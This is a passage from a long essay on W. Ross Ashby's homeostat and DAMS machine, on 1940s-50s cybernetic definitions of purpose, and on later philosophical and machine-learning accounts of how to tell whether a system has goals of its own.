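His solution, which he called a multistable system, consists of many small ultrastable systems joined through variables of the kind he had described to Klüver. The parts on either side of such a variable act independently while it stays constant, but once it begins to change, they act as one system and have to find a setting that suits both.

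Ashby worked out when such a system keeps an old adaptation. Suppose it adapts to environment A, then to B, and then returns to A. Its responses to A are unchanged if and only if variables that stay constant during those responses separate everything active in them from every switch that moved while the system adapted to B. The squares in Shannon's maze meet a similar condition by design. Ashby hoped that thresholds would meet it often enough without a designer, provided that the environment also separated into independent parts from time to time, which Bigelow doubted.

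A system must meet this condition to keep its adaptations, but that doesn't show that a randomly connected system will meet it. Ashby saw that two unrelated reactions might use the same parts, and that the trials needed for each new reaction would disturb switches already set for old ones. He wrote that such a system might well seem, at first sight, "doomed to fall into chaos". He thought habituation between the parts would reduce the interference, but admitted he had no rigorous proof that this and ultrastability would be enough for a brain of ten billion cells.

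### DAMS

By the time of the New York meeting, Ashby had been working for nearly two years on a machine to put this idea into practice. He called it DAMS, for dispersive and multistable system. "Dispersive" meant that different disturbances would set different parts in motion. The homeostat's wires conducted all the time, but DAMS had neon lamps among its connections. A neon lamp passes no current until the voltage across it reaches a certain level, so a lamp could keep two parts isolated until one was strongly disturbed.

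Ashby found the possible designs too complicated to work through on paper. Then it struck him that by his own theory the design shouldn't matter, and he resolved in his journal to "join all at random, and trust". This was a fair test of the theory, which held that a system assembled largely by chance would organise itself. He already found the machine exceedingly hard to understand when it had only ten valves. It grew to 100 randomly connected valves, according to *Other Index 4*, ashby.info's transcription of his index cards on the machine.

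DAMS did sometimes behave in an orderly way. One of Ashby's journal summaries from 1950 reads "Mark 13 DAMS works", and the next describes stability in the number of neons lit. This is a weaker kind of stability than the homeostat's, because the number can stay much the same while the particular neons that are lit keep changing. A later card refers to habituation. But in about two years of observation and rebuilding, Ashby could not get the whole machine to settle into an adapted pattern and keep it.

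His cards suggest several reasons. He judged DAMS too small to show multistability. He also wanted it to have many resting states so that it could store many different things, and he noted that this required its parts to be largely independent. Ten lamps that can each stay lit or unlit regardless of the others have 1,024 possible resting states, whereas ten lamps that all light or go out together have two. Because the connections were made at random, he could not control where the machine would fall between these extremes. He altered it to give more resting states, tried various patterns of connection, and looked for a way to eliminate circuits that oscillated.

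Another card records what was probably a deeper problem, that the thresholds of the neons do not do the same job as those of the relays in the homeostat. A relay in the homeostat closes only when a needle has gone too far, so the change that follows replaces a setting that has failed. A neon lamp lights whenever the voltage across it is high enough, whether or not anything has gone wrong. If changes in DAMS had no regular connection with failure, nothing would have made the machine drop its bad arrangements and keep its good ones.

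Ashby neglected DAMS from March 1953 until August 1956, when he returned to it and made notes for a second version. On one card, transcribed in ashby.info's *DAMS Mark II (Dispersive and Multistable System)*, he wrote that his artificial brain "must concentrate on selection". On a later card about the original machine, he wrote that "an ignoramus" had built it.

By then Ashby had a clearer idea of what had been missing. In *Volume 20 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal*, Ashby (1956) concluded that keeping reactions apart merely by giving them room was too wasteful, because r reactions would need about r² places. They need that many because the number of pairs that might collide grows roughly as the square of the number of reactions. Twenty reactions make 190 pairs, and if each reaction lands at random in one of 400 places, the chance that no two share a place is only about 62 per cent. A thousand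 reactions would need about a million places for similar odds.

He also realised that a system stops improving if correcting its mistakes can also upset the reactions it already has right. Suppose it has a hundred reactions to get right, and each correction repairs one wrong reaction but has a 2 per cent chance of upsetting each right one. When 50 are right, each correction repairs one reaction and upsets one other on average. If the number right rises above 50 by chance, it tends to fall back.

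Ashby answered that a correction must change only the switches responsible for the mistake. This requires a way to identify the responsible parts, and he considered using recent activity, so that a correction would affect only the parts that had just been in use. He noted that other people were already building machines on this principle. One was SNARC, which Marvin Minsky had built in 1951 to simulate a rat learning a maze. When its operator gave a reward, the machine strengthened the connections that had just been active.

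## Is the homeostat's behaviour purposeful?

Ashby could describe a machine as correcting its mistakes only because he had decided what it should do. In the homeostat, a setting is a mistake if it lets a needle stray past 45 degrees. The speakers in New York argued about adaptation and learning but hardly discussed whether this standard gives the machine a purpose.

Ashby came closest to addressing this question. Early in his talk he described the organism as a mechanism that "faces a hostile and difficult world" and whose fundamental task is to keep itself alive. Later the neuroscientist Gerhardt von Bonin suggested that an animal's brain breaks its environment down into patterns to deal with it. Ashby replied, "I assume that the brain works entirely for its own end", and von Bonin said, "Oh surely." Neither of them explained what a brain's end was or asked whether the homeostat had one.

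Bigelow had helped write a definition of purpose nine years earlier. It is the best guide to what he might have said about the homeostat's purposes, but applying it to the machine requires inference.

### The classification of 1943

In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces the definition to an anti-aircraft predictor that Wiener and Bigelow tried to build during the war. The device was meant to forecast, from tracking data, where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

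In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed studying any object, living or not, through its inputs and outputs. An output is any change the object produces in its surroundings, and an input is any outside event that changes the object. They deliberately left out how the object is built, which they assigned to a different kind of study they called functional. They defined behaviour as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings. Because this definition covers almost everything, they divided behaviour into kinds.

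Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for what it does, and passive if the energy comes directly from the input, as with a thrown stone. A soaring bird also behaves passively, because the energy it controls remains outside it.

Rosenblueth and colleagues divided active behaviour into purposeful and random. They called it purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", meaning a final condition that brings the object into a definite correlation, in space or time, with another object or event. They admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague, but they thought people knew what purpose was from their own voluntary acts. Someone who decides to drink from a glass chooses to bring it to the mouth, not to contract particular muscles by particular amounts.

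"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" classes some machines as purposeful and others as not. A roulette wheel is designed to have no purpose. A clock is designed for a purpose, but it does not move towards a final condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but it can also be fired at random. The paper does, however, count a torpedo that steers itself towards its target as purposeful in its own right.

Signals from the goal guide some purposeful behaviour, such as a torpedo's, along the way. A snake, however, strikes at a frog too fast for anything it sees during the strike to alter the movement. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled by negative feedback. But they also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require such feedback, which seems to exclude the snake's strike. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests that they used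 "feedback" in two senses. The snake needs a signal from the frog only to start its strike, while the torpedo needs signals throughout.

Feedback can also make behaviour worse. A machine following a moving light may overshoot by more each time it turns back, until it misses the light altogether. Similarly, when patients with damage to the cerebellum lift a glass of water, the hand swings more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. This comparison led Rosenblueth and colleagues to suggest that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

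The last division is between predictive and non-predictive behaviour. An amoeba simply follows the source it is reacting to. A cat runs towards where the mouse will be, which requires one prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires two, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target.

### Where the homeostat fits

The needles' behaviour is easy to classify when the homeostat is at a stable setting. If someone pushes a needle aside, current from the machine's own supply moves it back, so its behaviour is active. The needle returns to the centre whichever way it was pushed, so its behaviour is also purposeful. The needles' deviations produce the currents that reduce them, which is negative feedback. These currents depend on where the needles are now and involve no forecast of where they will be, so the needles' behaviour is non-predictive and falls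 in the same class as the amoeba's.

McCulloch had already stated in print, in a 1950 passage that Nahas quotes, that the state to which a self-correcting machine returns is "the goal, or aim, or end in and of the operation". On this view, the homeostat's needles would have a goal.

The definition of a goal fits the homeostat less well than it fits the torpedo, because it requires a correlation with another object or event. A torpedo's target is outside it, but the centre of a needle's trough is part of the homeostat. Ashby told the meeting that the machine represented "the whole thing, organism and environment", so one first has to decide which units are the organism. Blood sugar raises the same problem because the glucose is inside the animal. One can treat the pancreas as the object and the blood as its surroundings, but the definition is better suited to pursuit of an external target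 than to self-regulation.

The uniselectors are much harder to classify. A uniselector starts because a needle has gone too far and stops when the needle comes back, whereas a roulette wheel stops when it runs out of momentum, whatever number comes up. But the uniselector's steps are blind, so it can look like a roulette wheel with 25 pockets, and Rosenblueth and colleagues called active behaviour without a goal "purposeless (or random)".

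The homeostat is like a croupier who keeps spinning the wheel until the ball lands on red. Each spin is random, but the series of spins has a goal. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) has no place for this combination, because it treats "random" and "purposeful" as opposites. A single step of the homeostat's uniselector is random, but the whole run from the first failure to the final setting is directed to a goal, at least in the sense that it stops only when the goal is reached.

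The search does not fit the scheme's idea of feedback well either. For Rosenblueth and colleagues, feedback meant that the "margin of error" controls the behaviour. In a torpedo, the error can determine which way to turn and how sharply. In the homeostat, it determines only whether the machine changes its connections, not which connections come next. A needle at 50 degrees has the same effect on the switch as one at 80 degrees.

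The behavioural method creates a further difficulty for Bigelow. An observer who follows it doesn't open the boxes, so has no reason to consider the needles separately from the switches. The observer sees the needles move away from the centre, swing about for a while and then settle there. The same thing happens after someone reverses a connection or joins two magnets with a glass fibre. Judged by its behaviour, the homeostat looks more purposeful than the torpedo, which would steer away from its target if someone crossed its steering wires.

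Bigelow's description of the search as a "random discovery of an equilibrium" drew on what Ashby had told him about the machine's internal workings. He didn't strictly need that information, because a patient observer could find from outside that later attempts were no better than earlier ones. But the observer would also find that the attempts always stopped at the same result.

Bigelow could have accepted all this and still denied that the homeostat learns, because the 1943 paper treats purpose and learning separately. A torpedo, for example, has a purpose but doesn't need to learn. Rosenblueth and colleagues expected that a robot built with the parts then available would have only "quite rudimentary" learning and memory. The homeostat is therefore a hard case for Bigelow's classification of behaviour, but it doesn't show that he contradicted himself in New York.

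An older theory of purpose fits the homeostat better. Ralph Barton Perry, a philosopher who taught Wiener at Harvard, doubted that a thermostat had purposes, because nothing in its behaviour requires us to speak of means and ends. According to Nahas, Perry thought an animal learning by trial was different because it had two tendencies. The higher one keeps the animal trying and determines what counts as success. The lower one is the particular action the animal tries, and keeps if the action succeeds. Perry illustrated this with the saying "if at first you don't succeed, try, try again".

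In the homeostat, the relay with its 45-degree limit corresponds to the higher tendency, and the present setting corresponds to the lower. The random order of the trials therefore doesn't rule out calling the search purposeful, because only the means vary while the end stays fixed. Perry might still have denied that the machine had a purpose, because he also required the animal to adopt the end by its own activity, and Ashby had chosen the 45-degree limit.

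### Ashby's rule against explaining by purposes

In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby ruled out teleological explanations, so he would never explain an action by its later advantage to the animal. He assumed that an animal or machine acts as it does at any moment because its physical and chemical nature at that moment allows nothing else. He wanted to explain behaviour that looks purposeful, so starting from purposes would have been circular.

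Suppose a uniselector has stepped to its seventh position, which turns out to be stable. Ashby's rule allows the explanation that a needle passed 45 degrees, a relay closed, and a coil moved the switch on by one, but not the explanation that the switch moved because the seventh position would bring the needle back. The second explanation is also false, because the switch would have moved there even if the position had been unstable. The machine ends up at a stable setting because it leaves the settings that fail, and explaining this doesn't require a purpose either.

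Under Ashby's rule, an observer can still use a goal to make predictions. If she knows that the needles usually end up at the centre, but nothing about the 390,625 settings, she can predict that the needles will return there after the operator reverses a connection. Her prediction is less detailed than one based on the full wiring, which would also give the final setting and the time needed to reach it. Her prediction will also be wrong if no setting is stable. But if she can't examine the wiring, using a goal may be the only practical way to predict what the machine will do.

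Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that teleology had a bad name because people took it to mean that a cause could come later than its effect. Their definition of purpose did not imply this, and a fully determinate machine could have purpose in their sense. Ashby's rule is therefore compatible with their definition.

The 1943 paper "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" does not explain how a machine could come to have the right connections without an engineer's help. The torpedo it discusses, like Watt's governor, leaves the factory correctly connected. Ashby set out to explain how a machine could acquire those connections without an engineer, and he wanted to derive goal-seeking from mechanism alone.

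Ashby's remark to von Bonin that the brain works "for its own end" seems to break his rule. He probably meant that a brain divides up its surroundings in whatever way keeps the animal's essential variables within their limits. He could have said, without mentioning ends, that the brain keeps changing its organisation until the variables stay within those limits. The remark was also imprecise, because the variables belong to the whole animal. Blood sugar, for instance, matters to the heart as well as the brain.

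### Why Wiener admired the machine

Wiener was much more enthusiastic than Bigelow. In the 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, his book on cybernetics for general readers, he praised Ashby's idea of an "unpurposeful random mechanism which seeks for its own purpose" as one of the great philosophical contributions of the time. The words "unpurposeful" and "random" recall the 1943 classification. Wiener seems to have classed the mechanism as purposeless and admired it because it could produce purposeful behaviour.

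Wiener based his argument on a comparison with Darwin. Natural selection removes poorly adapted forms of life, and those that remain look as if they had been made for a purpose. Wiener argued that a machine with a haphazard structure similarly has some patterns of activity that are close to equilibrium and last a long time, and others that soon disappear. He concluded that the machine comes to look purposeful because its purposeless states don't last.

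The earlier figures for the homeostat illustrate this. If one setting in ten thousand is stable, the search takes about seven hours on average. Suppose the machine then runs undisturbed for the rest of a 30-day month. A visitor who arrives at a random moment has about a 1 per cent chance of finding it still searching. Otherwise the visitor sees four needles that return to the centre when pushed.

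Wiener was right that nobody has to design the particular solution, but something has to remove the failures. Unstable settings in the homeostat are short-lived only because Ashby fitted relays that replace them. If he had disconnected the uniselectors, a bad setting would have lasted as long as the power was on, with the needles pressed against the ends of their troughs. In Darwinian evolution, death and failure to reproduce remove the unsuccessful variants.

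### Taylor's objection and the reply

Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, argued that the 1943 definition would make almost anything purposeful. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, noted that even a still object "behaves" under the 1943 paper's definition of behaviour if the things around it are moving. He added that Rosenblueth and colleagues had not defined "correlation", which ordinarily means that two things stand in some mutual relationship. Anything that stops does so at some place and time, so it always reaches a final condition correlated with something.

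Nahas gives two of Taylor's examples, a roulette wheel to which someone adds a weight and a clock that happens to break down at midnight on 1 January. By the 1943 definition, both would suddenly become purposeful.

If the operator disconnects the homeostat's uniselectors and sets the knobs so that the needles move away from the centre, they come to rest at the ends of their troughs. This is a final condition with a definite position, and a needle moved a little way back returns to the end. By the 1943 definition, the machine therefore has the purpose of pressing its needles against the ends. Flipping a commutator may give it the opposite purpose of keeping them at the centre. If both count as purposes, calling the machine purposeful adds little to a description of where its needles stop.

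Rosenblueth and Wiener answered Taylor the same year, without Bigelow, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They accepted the weighted roulette wheel as purposeful, and changed their classification so that passive behaviour, such as that of the wheel or a compass needle, could be purposeful too. They insisted that purpose must be recognisable "from the nature of the act", without studying how the object is built. If a car were chasing a man to run him down, they asked, what important difference would it make to the analysis whether a human being or a set of mechanical controls was steering it?

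Studying the act can at least distinguish the weighted wheel from the broken clock. The wheel tends to stop in the same place when someone spins it repeatedly from different positions, but there is no reason to expect a repaired clock to break down at midnight again. But if the wheel and the compass count as purposeful, the class of purposeful things becomes very large and would presumably include a marble in a bowl. Repetition doesn't exclude the runaway needles either, because they return to the ends of their troughs every time.

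Without its uniselectors, the homeostat can come to rest with its needles either inside the limit or at the ends of their troughs. With the uniselectors connected, a needle that stays at the end of its trough keeps its switch stepping, so the machine can rest only with its needles inside the limit. An observer who tries different pushes, connections and obstacles will find that it keeps reaching this condition, often with different settings. This is a good reason to count the switching as part of the machine's purposeful behaviour, although each step is random.

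Taylor also raised the problem of goals that don't exist. Perry had earlier given the example of someone hunting for a pin that isn't there. The homeostat is in a similar position if none of its settings is stable in its present environment. It will keep switching until it wears out or someone turns it off. Because it never reaches a final condition, its search has no purpose by the 1943 definition. But whether a search is purposeful shouldn't depend on whether there is anything to find, and during the first hour this homeostat may behave just like one that will find a stable setting in the seventh hour.

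One could repair the definition by making the goal the condition in which the behaviour would stop, whether or not it ever does. The homeostat's goal would then be to have all four needles within their limits. Someone who has studied the relays can identify this goal at once, but an observer restricted to the machine's behaviour can do so only after seeing it succeed in other environments. This is a drawback of Rosenblueth and Wiener's rule against looking inside the machine.

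In a further answer to Rosenblueth and Wiener, Taylor said that purpose required a desire for some future result and a belief that the behaviour would help bring it about. He used both words broadly. If a man's chair collapses under him, for instance, he can be said to have believed it would hold him, even if he had not thought about it. Taylor accepted that we usually have to infer other people's purposes from what they do. But he thought behaviour was purposeful only if the agent had the desire and belief, whereas Rosenblueth and Wiener thought the observable act was enough.

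The homeostat does not fit Taylor's account of purpose well. Nothing in it corresponds to a belief that the next setting will work, since it would move to that setting regardless. A person trying a bunch of unmarked keys may not believe that the next key will fit either, but does believe that trying them is a way to open the door. Only Ashby had such a belief about the homeostat's search. He had connected the relays to the switches because he expected the search to succeed.

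## Whose goals does a goal-seeking machine have?

Saying that a machine has a goal can mean three things. It can mean that the machine reaches a certain condition, as a river reaches the sea without anything in it representing the sea. It can mean that something inside the machine represents that condition and governs what the machine does, as a car's navigation system stores an address and guides the car to it. Or it can mean that the goal is the machine's own, as the destination is the driver's because the driver, not the navigation system, wants to get there.

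When Bigelow said that the homeostat found a solution, he granted that it reaches a goal, since a solution has to solve something. The definition of purpose he had helped write in 1943 supports no more than this, because it depends on a machine's behaviour and not on what is inside it. Pitts and McCulloch credited the homeostat with learning, but it learns a way to make its needles settle, which is a means to an end. In 1950, McCulloch came closer to saying that a self-correcting machine uses its goal when he placed that goal "in and of the operation".

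Ashby's account also supports that claim, because his relays respond to whether each needle is inside its limit. He told Time that ordinary calculating machines, unlike his, merely take orders. But a burglar alarm also goes off without orders, and the householder is the one who wants burglars kept out. Ashby said that the brain works "for its own end", but he said of the homeostat only that the central position counted "arbitrarily" as the optimum. None of the four men's positions implies that the homeostat's goal is its own.

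### Where the limits came from

Ashby chose the angle of 45 degrees and the rule that a relay closes beyond it, but nobody chose the setting at which the machine comes to rest.

If a technician rewired the four relays so that each one moved its uniselector while the needle was inside 45 degrees and stopped it while the needle was outside, nothing in the machine would counteract the rewiring. The machine would leave every stable setting and stop at the first setting that held all four needles out towards the ends of their troughs.

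As the rewired machine shows, the homeostat uses a goal in the sense that a technician can change what counts as success without changing the connections that move its needles. The relays set the standard for success, and they are separate from those connections. In contrast, the shape of a bowl determines both where a marble stops and how it gets there.

Each of the four relays can work in either of two ways, so Ashby could have given the machine any of 16 goals. Choosing one takes four bits. If one setting in ten thousand is stable, the machine's search for a stable setting adds about 13 bits of selection that Ashby didn't have to supply. Most of the selection therefore takes place in the machine's trials, but Ashby's choice determines their goal.

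Late in life Ashby wrote a paper called "Setting Goals in Cybernetic Systems". In *Mechanisms of Intelligence*, his collection of Ashby's papers, Conant (1981) grouped it with those on the flow of information. This fits Ashby's view that any system that selects better than chance does so because it has received information. He recorded that view in his card index, part of which the Cybernetics Society has published. Another card reads, "A computer knows no ethics, only its set goal."

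For living things, Ashby's answer was natural selection. He wrote on one card that the goals of a species are what natural selection has driven it to, and on another that the species itself is "fundamentally aimless". Animals whose glands let their blood sugar fall below 0.06 per cent tended to die before they could breed. The survivors passed on glands that act in time to prevent this, though nobody had set that limit as a goal. Ashby thought the genes leave much of the rest open. They give a kitten a mechanism that can learn from mice how to catch them, but don't specify the method. The genes' role is roughly like Ashby's when he fixed the homeostat's relays, and the kitten's experience corresponds to the machine's search.

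An animal's limits are less rigid than the homeostat's. McCulloch recalled in *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* that the value a body seeks may change with the demands made on it. In a fever, for example, the body maintains a higher temperature than usual. One could build a homeostat that adjusted its own 45-degree limits, but the builder would have to supply the rule for adjusting them. Natural selection likewise supplied the mechanism that raises the body's temperature in a fever.

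It is hard to deny that the homeostat has a goal of its own merely because the goal came from outside. A cat didn't choose to get hungry, so the same argument would deny that the cat has a goal of its own.

A designer's purpose doesn't prevent the thing designed from having goals. If a shepherd breeds dogs for their urge to herd, the dogs still want to herd. It is natural to call the homeostat's goal Ashby's, because the 45 degrees served a purpose he already had, whereas natural selection had no purpose in producing cats that want to eat. But this difference in origin doesn't settle whether the homeostat has goals, so whatever it lacks must be due to what it is like now.

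### Which part is the organism?

In the reversal demonstration, Ashby treated unit 1 as the organism and unit 2 as its environment. There are 14 ways to divide the four units into organism and environment with at least one unit in each, and the machine works the same under all of them. At the meeting, Ashby described the arrangement as a machine within a machine.

Ashby recognises in his book that the boundary between organism and environment is partly a matter of choice. If a mechanic with an artificial arm is repairing an engine, one can count the arm as part of the mechanic or as part of the machinery he is struggling with. The choice can also determine which goal one finds. Ashby describes a bird chasing a butterfly, where each animal is part of the other's environment, along with the air. Someone who takes the bird as the organism will see a pursuit, while someone who takes the butterfly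 as the organism will see an escape.

The homeostat's construction sometimes gives a good reason to call one unit the organism and the others its environment. In the reversal demonstration, that unit was unit 1, because only it had a working uniselector and so could change how it responded. When all four uniselectors are working, each unit adjusts to the other three, and nothing in the machine marks one of them as the organism.

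### What more than stability?

Taylor's objection to the 1943 definition applies here too. If reaching a stable state were enough for having a goal, even the marble would have one. Anyone who says that the homeostat has a goal and the marble doesn't must therefore name a further condition that only the homeostat meets.

One old proposal is that a goal belongs to whatever pursues it persistently and by varied means. The American psychologist William James wrote in 1890 that iron filings move straight towards a magnet, as Romeo does towards Juliet. If a card is in the way, the filings press against it, but Romeo finds a way over a wall. The homeostat is more like Romeo, because it reached stability again after Ashby reversed a connection or joined two magnets with a glass fibre. This supports the claim that it seeks something, but doesn't make the goal its own, since a hired detective will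 try one method after another to find a person whom only the client wants to find.

Another possible test of whether a goal belongs to a machine is whether the machine represents it. In the homeostat, the relays seem the most likely part to do this, but it is unclear what they represent. Ashby called the centre of the trough the optimum. Yet if a steady outside current held a needle at 30 degrees, the relay would stay open and no search would begin, so the machine's standard is "inside 45 degrees". Or the standard may be only "no current in the uniselector's coil", because cutting the wire to the coil would stop the switch regardless of the needle's position.

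In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise the same difficulty about a mouse that runs towards cheese. Its goal might be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. An experimenter can rule out some of these by swapping the cheese or feeding the mouse first, but each answer raises a finer question. They add that a goal need not be wholly inside the creature that has it. A mouse that has learned to find cheese may be looking only for something yellow. Likewise, the homeostat's relay responds to a current, which stands for blood sugar only because an observer says so.

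Rajcic and Søgaard also tested whether a goal shows in a system's internal settings. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two tasks, then gave the networks' raw weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to two kinds of program that had to identify which task each network had learned. Neither did better than chance. A thousand homeostats at rest would be similarly hard to interpret, because their uniselectors could be in a thousand different combinations with nothing obvious in common. But a network's weights determine everything it does, so they must contain the answer in some form. The experiment shows that these programs failed to find it, which is a weaker result than Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion that networks don't directly encode goals.

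Whether reaching a goal benefits a system isn't a reliable test of whether the goal is the system's own, though benefit may matter for whether the system has interests. A torpedo destroys itself by reaching its target, people pursue cigarettes, and a tree benefits from rain without pursuing it. The homeostat would fail this test because the quantities it controls are not the ones that keep it working. Keeping its blood sugar up benefits a cat, but a needle at the end of its trough does the homeostat no harm. The machine would stop working properly if the water in its troughs dried up, since the needles' wires would lose contact, but none of its relays responds to the water level.

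### Dennett and the usefulness of goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a fourth candidate, usefulness for prediction. He distinguished several ways to predict what a thing will do. One can work from the laws of physics (the physical stance), assume that the thing will work as its designer intended (the design stance), or treat it as a rational agent and ask what it would do given its beliefs and desires (the intentional stance). For Dennett, a thing has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance predicts its behavior well and in many circumstances, and there is no further fact about whether it "really" has them.

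The intentional stance predicts where the homeostat's needles will end up but not how they will get there. A rational agent that wanted the needles inside the limit would remember which settings had failed, and the homeostat doesn't. The design stance predicts its behaviour better, using the rule that each switch steps while its needle is out of range. Dennett regarded the thermostat as about the simplest artefact for which the intentional stance is worth taking, and the homeostat is not much more complex.

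Dennett's view makes goals depend on a strategy that somebody adopts, but he denied that this leaves everything to the observer. Whether a strategy predicts well is a fact, and an observer who expected the homeostat's needles to run to the ends of their troughs would be wrong. A successful prediction doesn't show whose goal it is, though, since we can predict a chauffeur's route from the employer's plans.

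### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They call a system a device if one describes it by the output it gives for each input, and an agent if one describes it by the goal it pursues. An observer watches the system and works out how probable its behaviour would be under each kind of description. Call these probabilities D for the device descriptions and A for the agent descriptions, each averaged over all the descriptions the observer allows. If the observer starts with even odds, the probability that the system is an agent is

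A/(A + D)

They tried this on a triangle moving about a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. When it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, which it could have reached in 36, the odds still strongly favoured an agent. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, they favoured a device by more than two hundred million to one. Following the walls also counted as device behaviour, because the simple rule "turn right at a wall" describes it. After a hundred random moves, the probability of a device was 92 per cent.

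Here is how the calculation might go for one of the homeostat's uniselectors. Suppose an observer sees it fail, step to the next position, fail, step again, fail and step once more. The device description "after a failure, move to the next position" predicts all three steps with certainty, so D is 1. An agent that wanted the needle inside the limit, but had no idea which position would work, might try any of the 24 other positions, then any of the remaining 23, then any of 22. The chance that it would make exactly these moves is

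A = 1/(24 × 23 × 22) = 1/12,144

On these figures, the uniselector is almost certainly a device. But if the observer also considers agents that search in order, as Bigelow would have had them do, describing the uniselector as such an agent predicts its steps equally well. And if the observer records only whether the switch steps or stays, the device and agent descriptions make the same predictions, so the odds do not change.

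The result changes again for an observer who can't open the boxes. A full description of the homeostat as a device would now have to include the randomly chosen components at all one hundred switch positions, while its goal can be described in one sentence. Orseau and colleagues make a similar point about the network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo. Described as a device, it is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but it is easy to describe as wanting to win. They start by giving shorter descriptions more weight, which favours describing the homeostat as an agent, but this advantage fades as evidence accumulates. Somebody who watched for long enough could work out the wiring, and would then predict the needles better from the wiring than from the goal. With enough time and computing power, the same might be true of a cat, if Ashby was right that animals are determinate.

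Orseau and colleagues accept that their probability is subjective and depends on what the observer knows. That is reasonable for measuring how useful a description is, but less useful for deciding whether the homeostat differs from a marble, because observers who know different things can reach different answers about the same machine.

### Changing what actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does what something trying to stop the water would do. They therefore define an agent as a system that would change its policy, the rule that connects what it senses with what it does, if its actions affected the world differently. The rock would not adapt if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby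 (1956) similarly wrote that cybernetics studies all the behaviours a machine could produce, not just the one it produces here and now.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

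0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose the ice changes so that the mouse usually goes the opposite way from the one it chooses, and the two slipping probabilities swap. Choosing right now gives 0.30 and choosing left gives 0.70. A mouse that has had time to discover this will start choosing left, and so it counts as an agent.

A thermostat fails the test because, if somebody altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch the heater on when the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known of the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it together as an agent, but not the thermostat alone.

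Reversing the connection looks like the same experiment on the homeostat. The commutator controls how unit 1's actions affect unit 2. Unit 1's uniselector holds the unit's policy, since it determines how needle 1 responds to needle 2. When Ashby flipped the commutator, the homeostat changed its policy because its actions had a different effect, and no designer had to intervene. Unlike the thermostat, the homeostat therefore meets the definition as Kenton and colleagues state it.

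The homeostat doesn't pass the test every time. In the earlier example of two units, three quarters of the uniselector's values were stable before the reversal, and half were stable both before and after it. So in two cases out of three, the needles come back anyway and the policy doesn't change. The homeostat switches only when its present setting has become unstable, whereas the mouse switches because the other direction has become better.

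A stricter part of the test checks whether a system changes its policy for the sake of what its actions bring about. Kenton and colleagues cut the actions off from all their effects. An agent should then stop adjusting, because nothing it does can make any difference. Suppose someone disconnects the coil that moves needle 1 and holds the needle by hand. The uniselector stays still if the needle is held at the centre, but if it is held at 60 degrees, the uniselector keeps stepping through its positions, although none of them can now bring the needle back. Because it steps whether or not stepping can move the needle, the homeostat is not an agent by this stricter standard.

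That result reflects the standard as much as the machine. The mathematics assumes agents that know how their situation has changed, always choose the best policy, and never switch without a reason. An animal, such as Jennings's Paramecium in hot water, can often learn that it is helpless only by trying. The homeostat shares this weakness with many creatures usually thought to have goals.

The test's result also depends on which quantities the observer includes in the model. Kenton and colleagues point out that if a model leaves out what a system ultimately pursues, their method will label the things that lead to it as the goal. If a model of the homeostat included the needles but not the relays, the method would identify the needles' positions as the goal. With the relays included, it would locate the goal in them instead.

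### Measuring how hard a system tries

MacDermott and colleagues proposed in 2024 to measure a system's goal-directedness by how well one can predict its choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal. The measure is lowest for random choices and highest when the system always makes the one best choice. The homeostat gets the lowest score if the choice is which position to try next, because it does no better than chance, and the highest if the choice is whether to step or stay, because it always chooses correctly.

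Rajcic and Søgaard test this measure on odd cases, such as a maze without cheese. The mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese is then zero, however hard it searches, because nothing it does affects the outcome. A homeostat with no stable setting would score zero for the same reason.

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) measure how far a language model uses its capabilities towards a goal it has been given. They estimate its capabilities on smaller tasks, work out how well a model with those capabilities could do on the whole task, and compare that with its actual performance. Most of the models they tested fell short of what they could have done. The homeostat would probably get full marks, because all it can do about a needle out of range is step its switch, and it always does so. A system can therefore score high because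 it has few capabilities to leave unused. The experimenters also supply the goal, so the score doesn't show whether a model has goals of its own.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because every measure reflects the fit between a system and the model an observer uses to describe it. They are right that the homeostat's score depends on what one counts as its choice. But speed also depends on a frame of reference, and two people who agree on the frame can measure it and get the same answer. Similarly, observers who agree that the uniselector's position is unit 1's policy can objectively check whether that policy changes when somebody flips the commutator.

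### Training instead of random switching

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its weights so that it becomes more likely to repeat the kinds of actions that earned more reward. The designers choose what to reward but not the resulting weights, just as Ashby chose the 45 degrees but not the homeostat's final setting. But reward guides each adjustment, and each builds on the last, so training can produce systems far more complicated than random switching would ever reach. Such a system may contain a map of its surroundings or a record of its progress through a task, neither of which the homeostat has.

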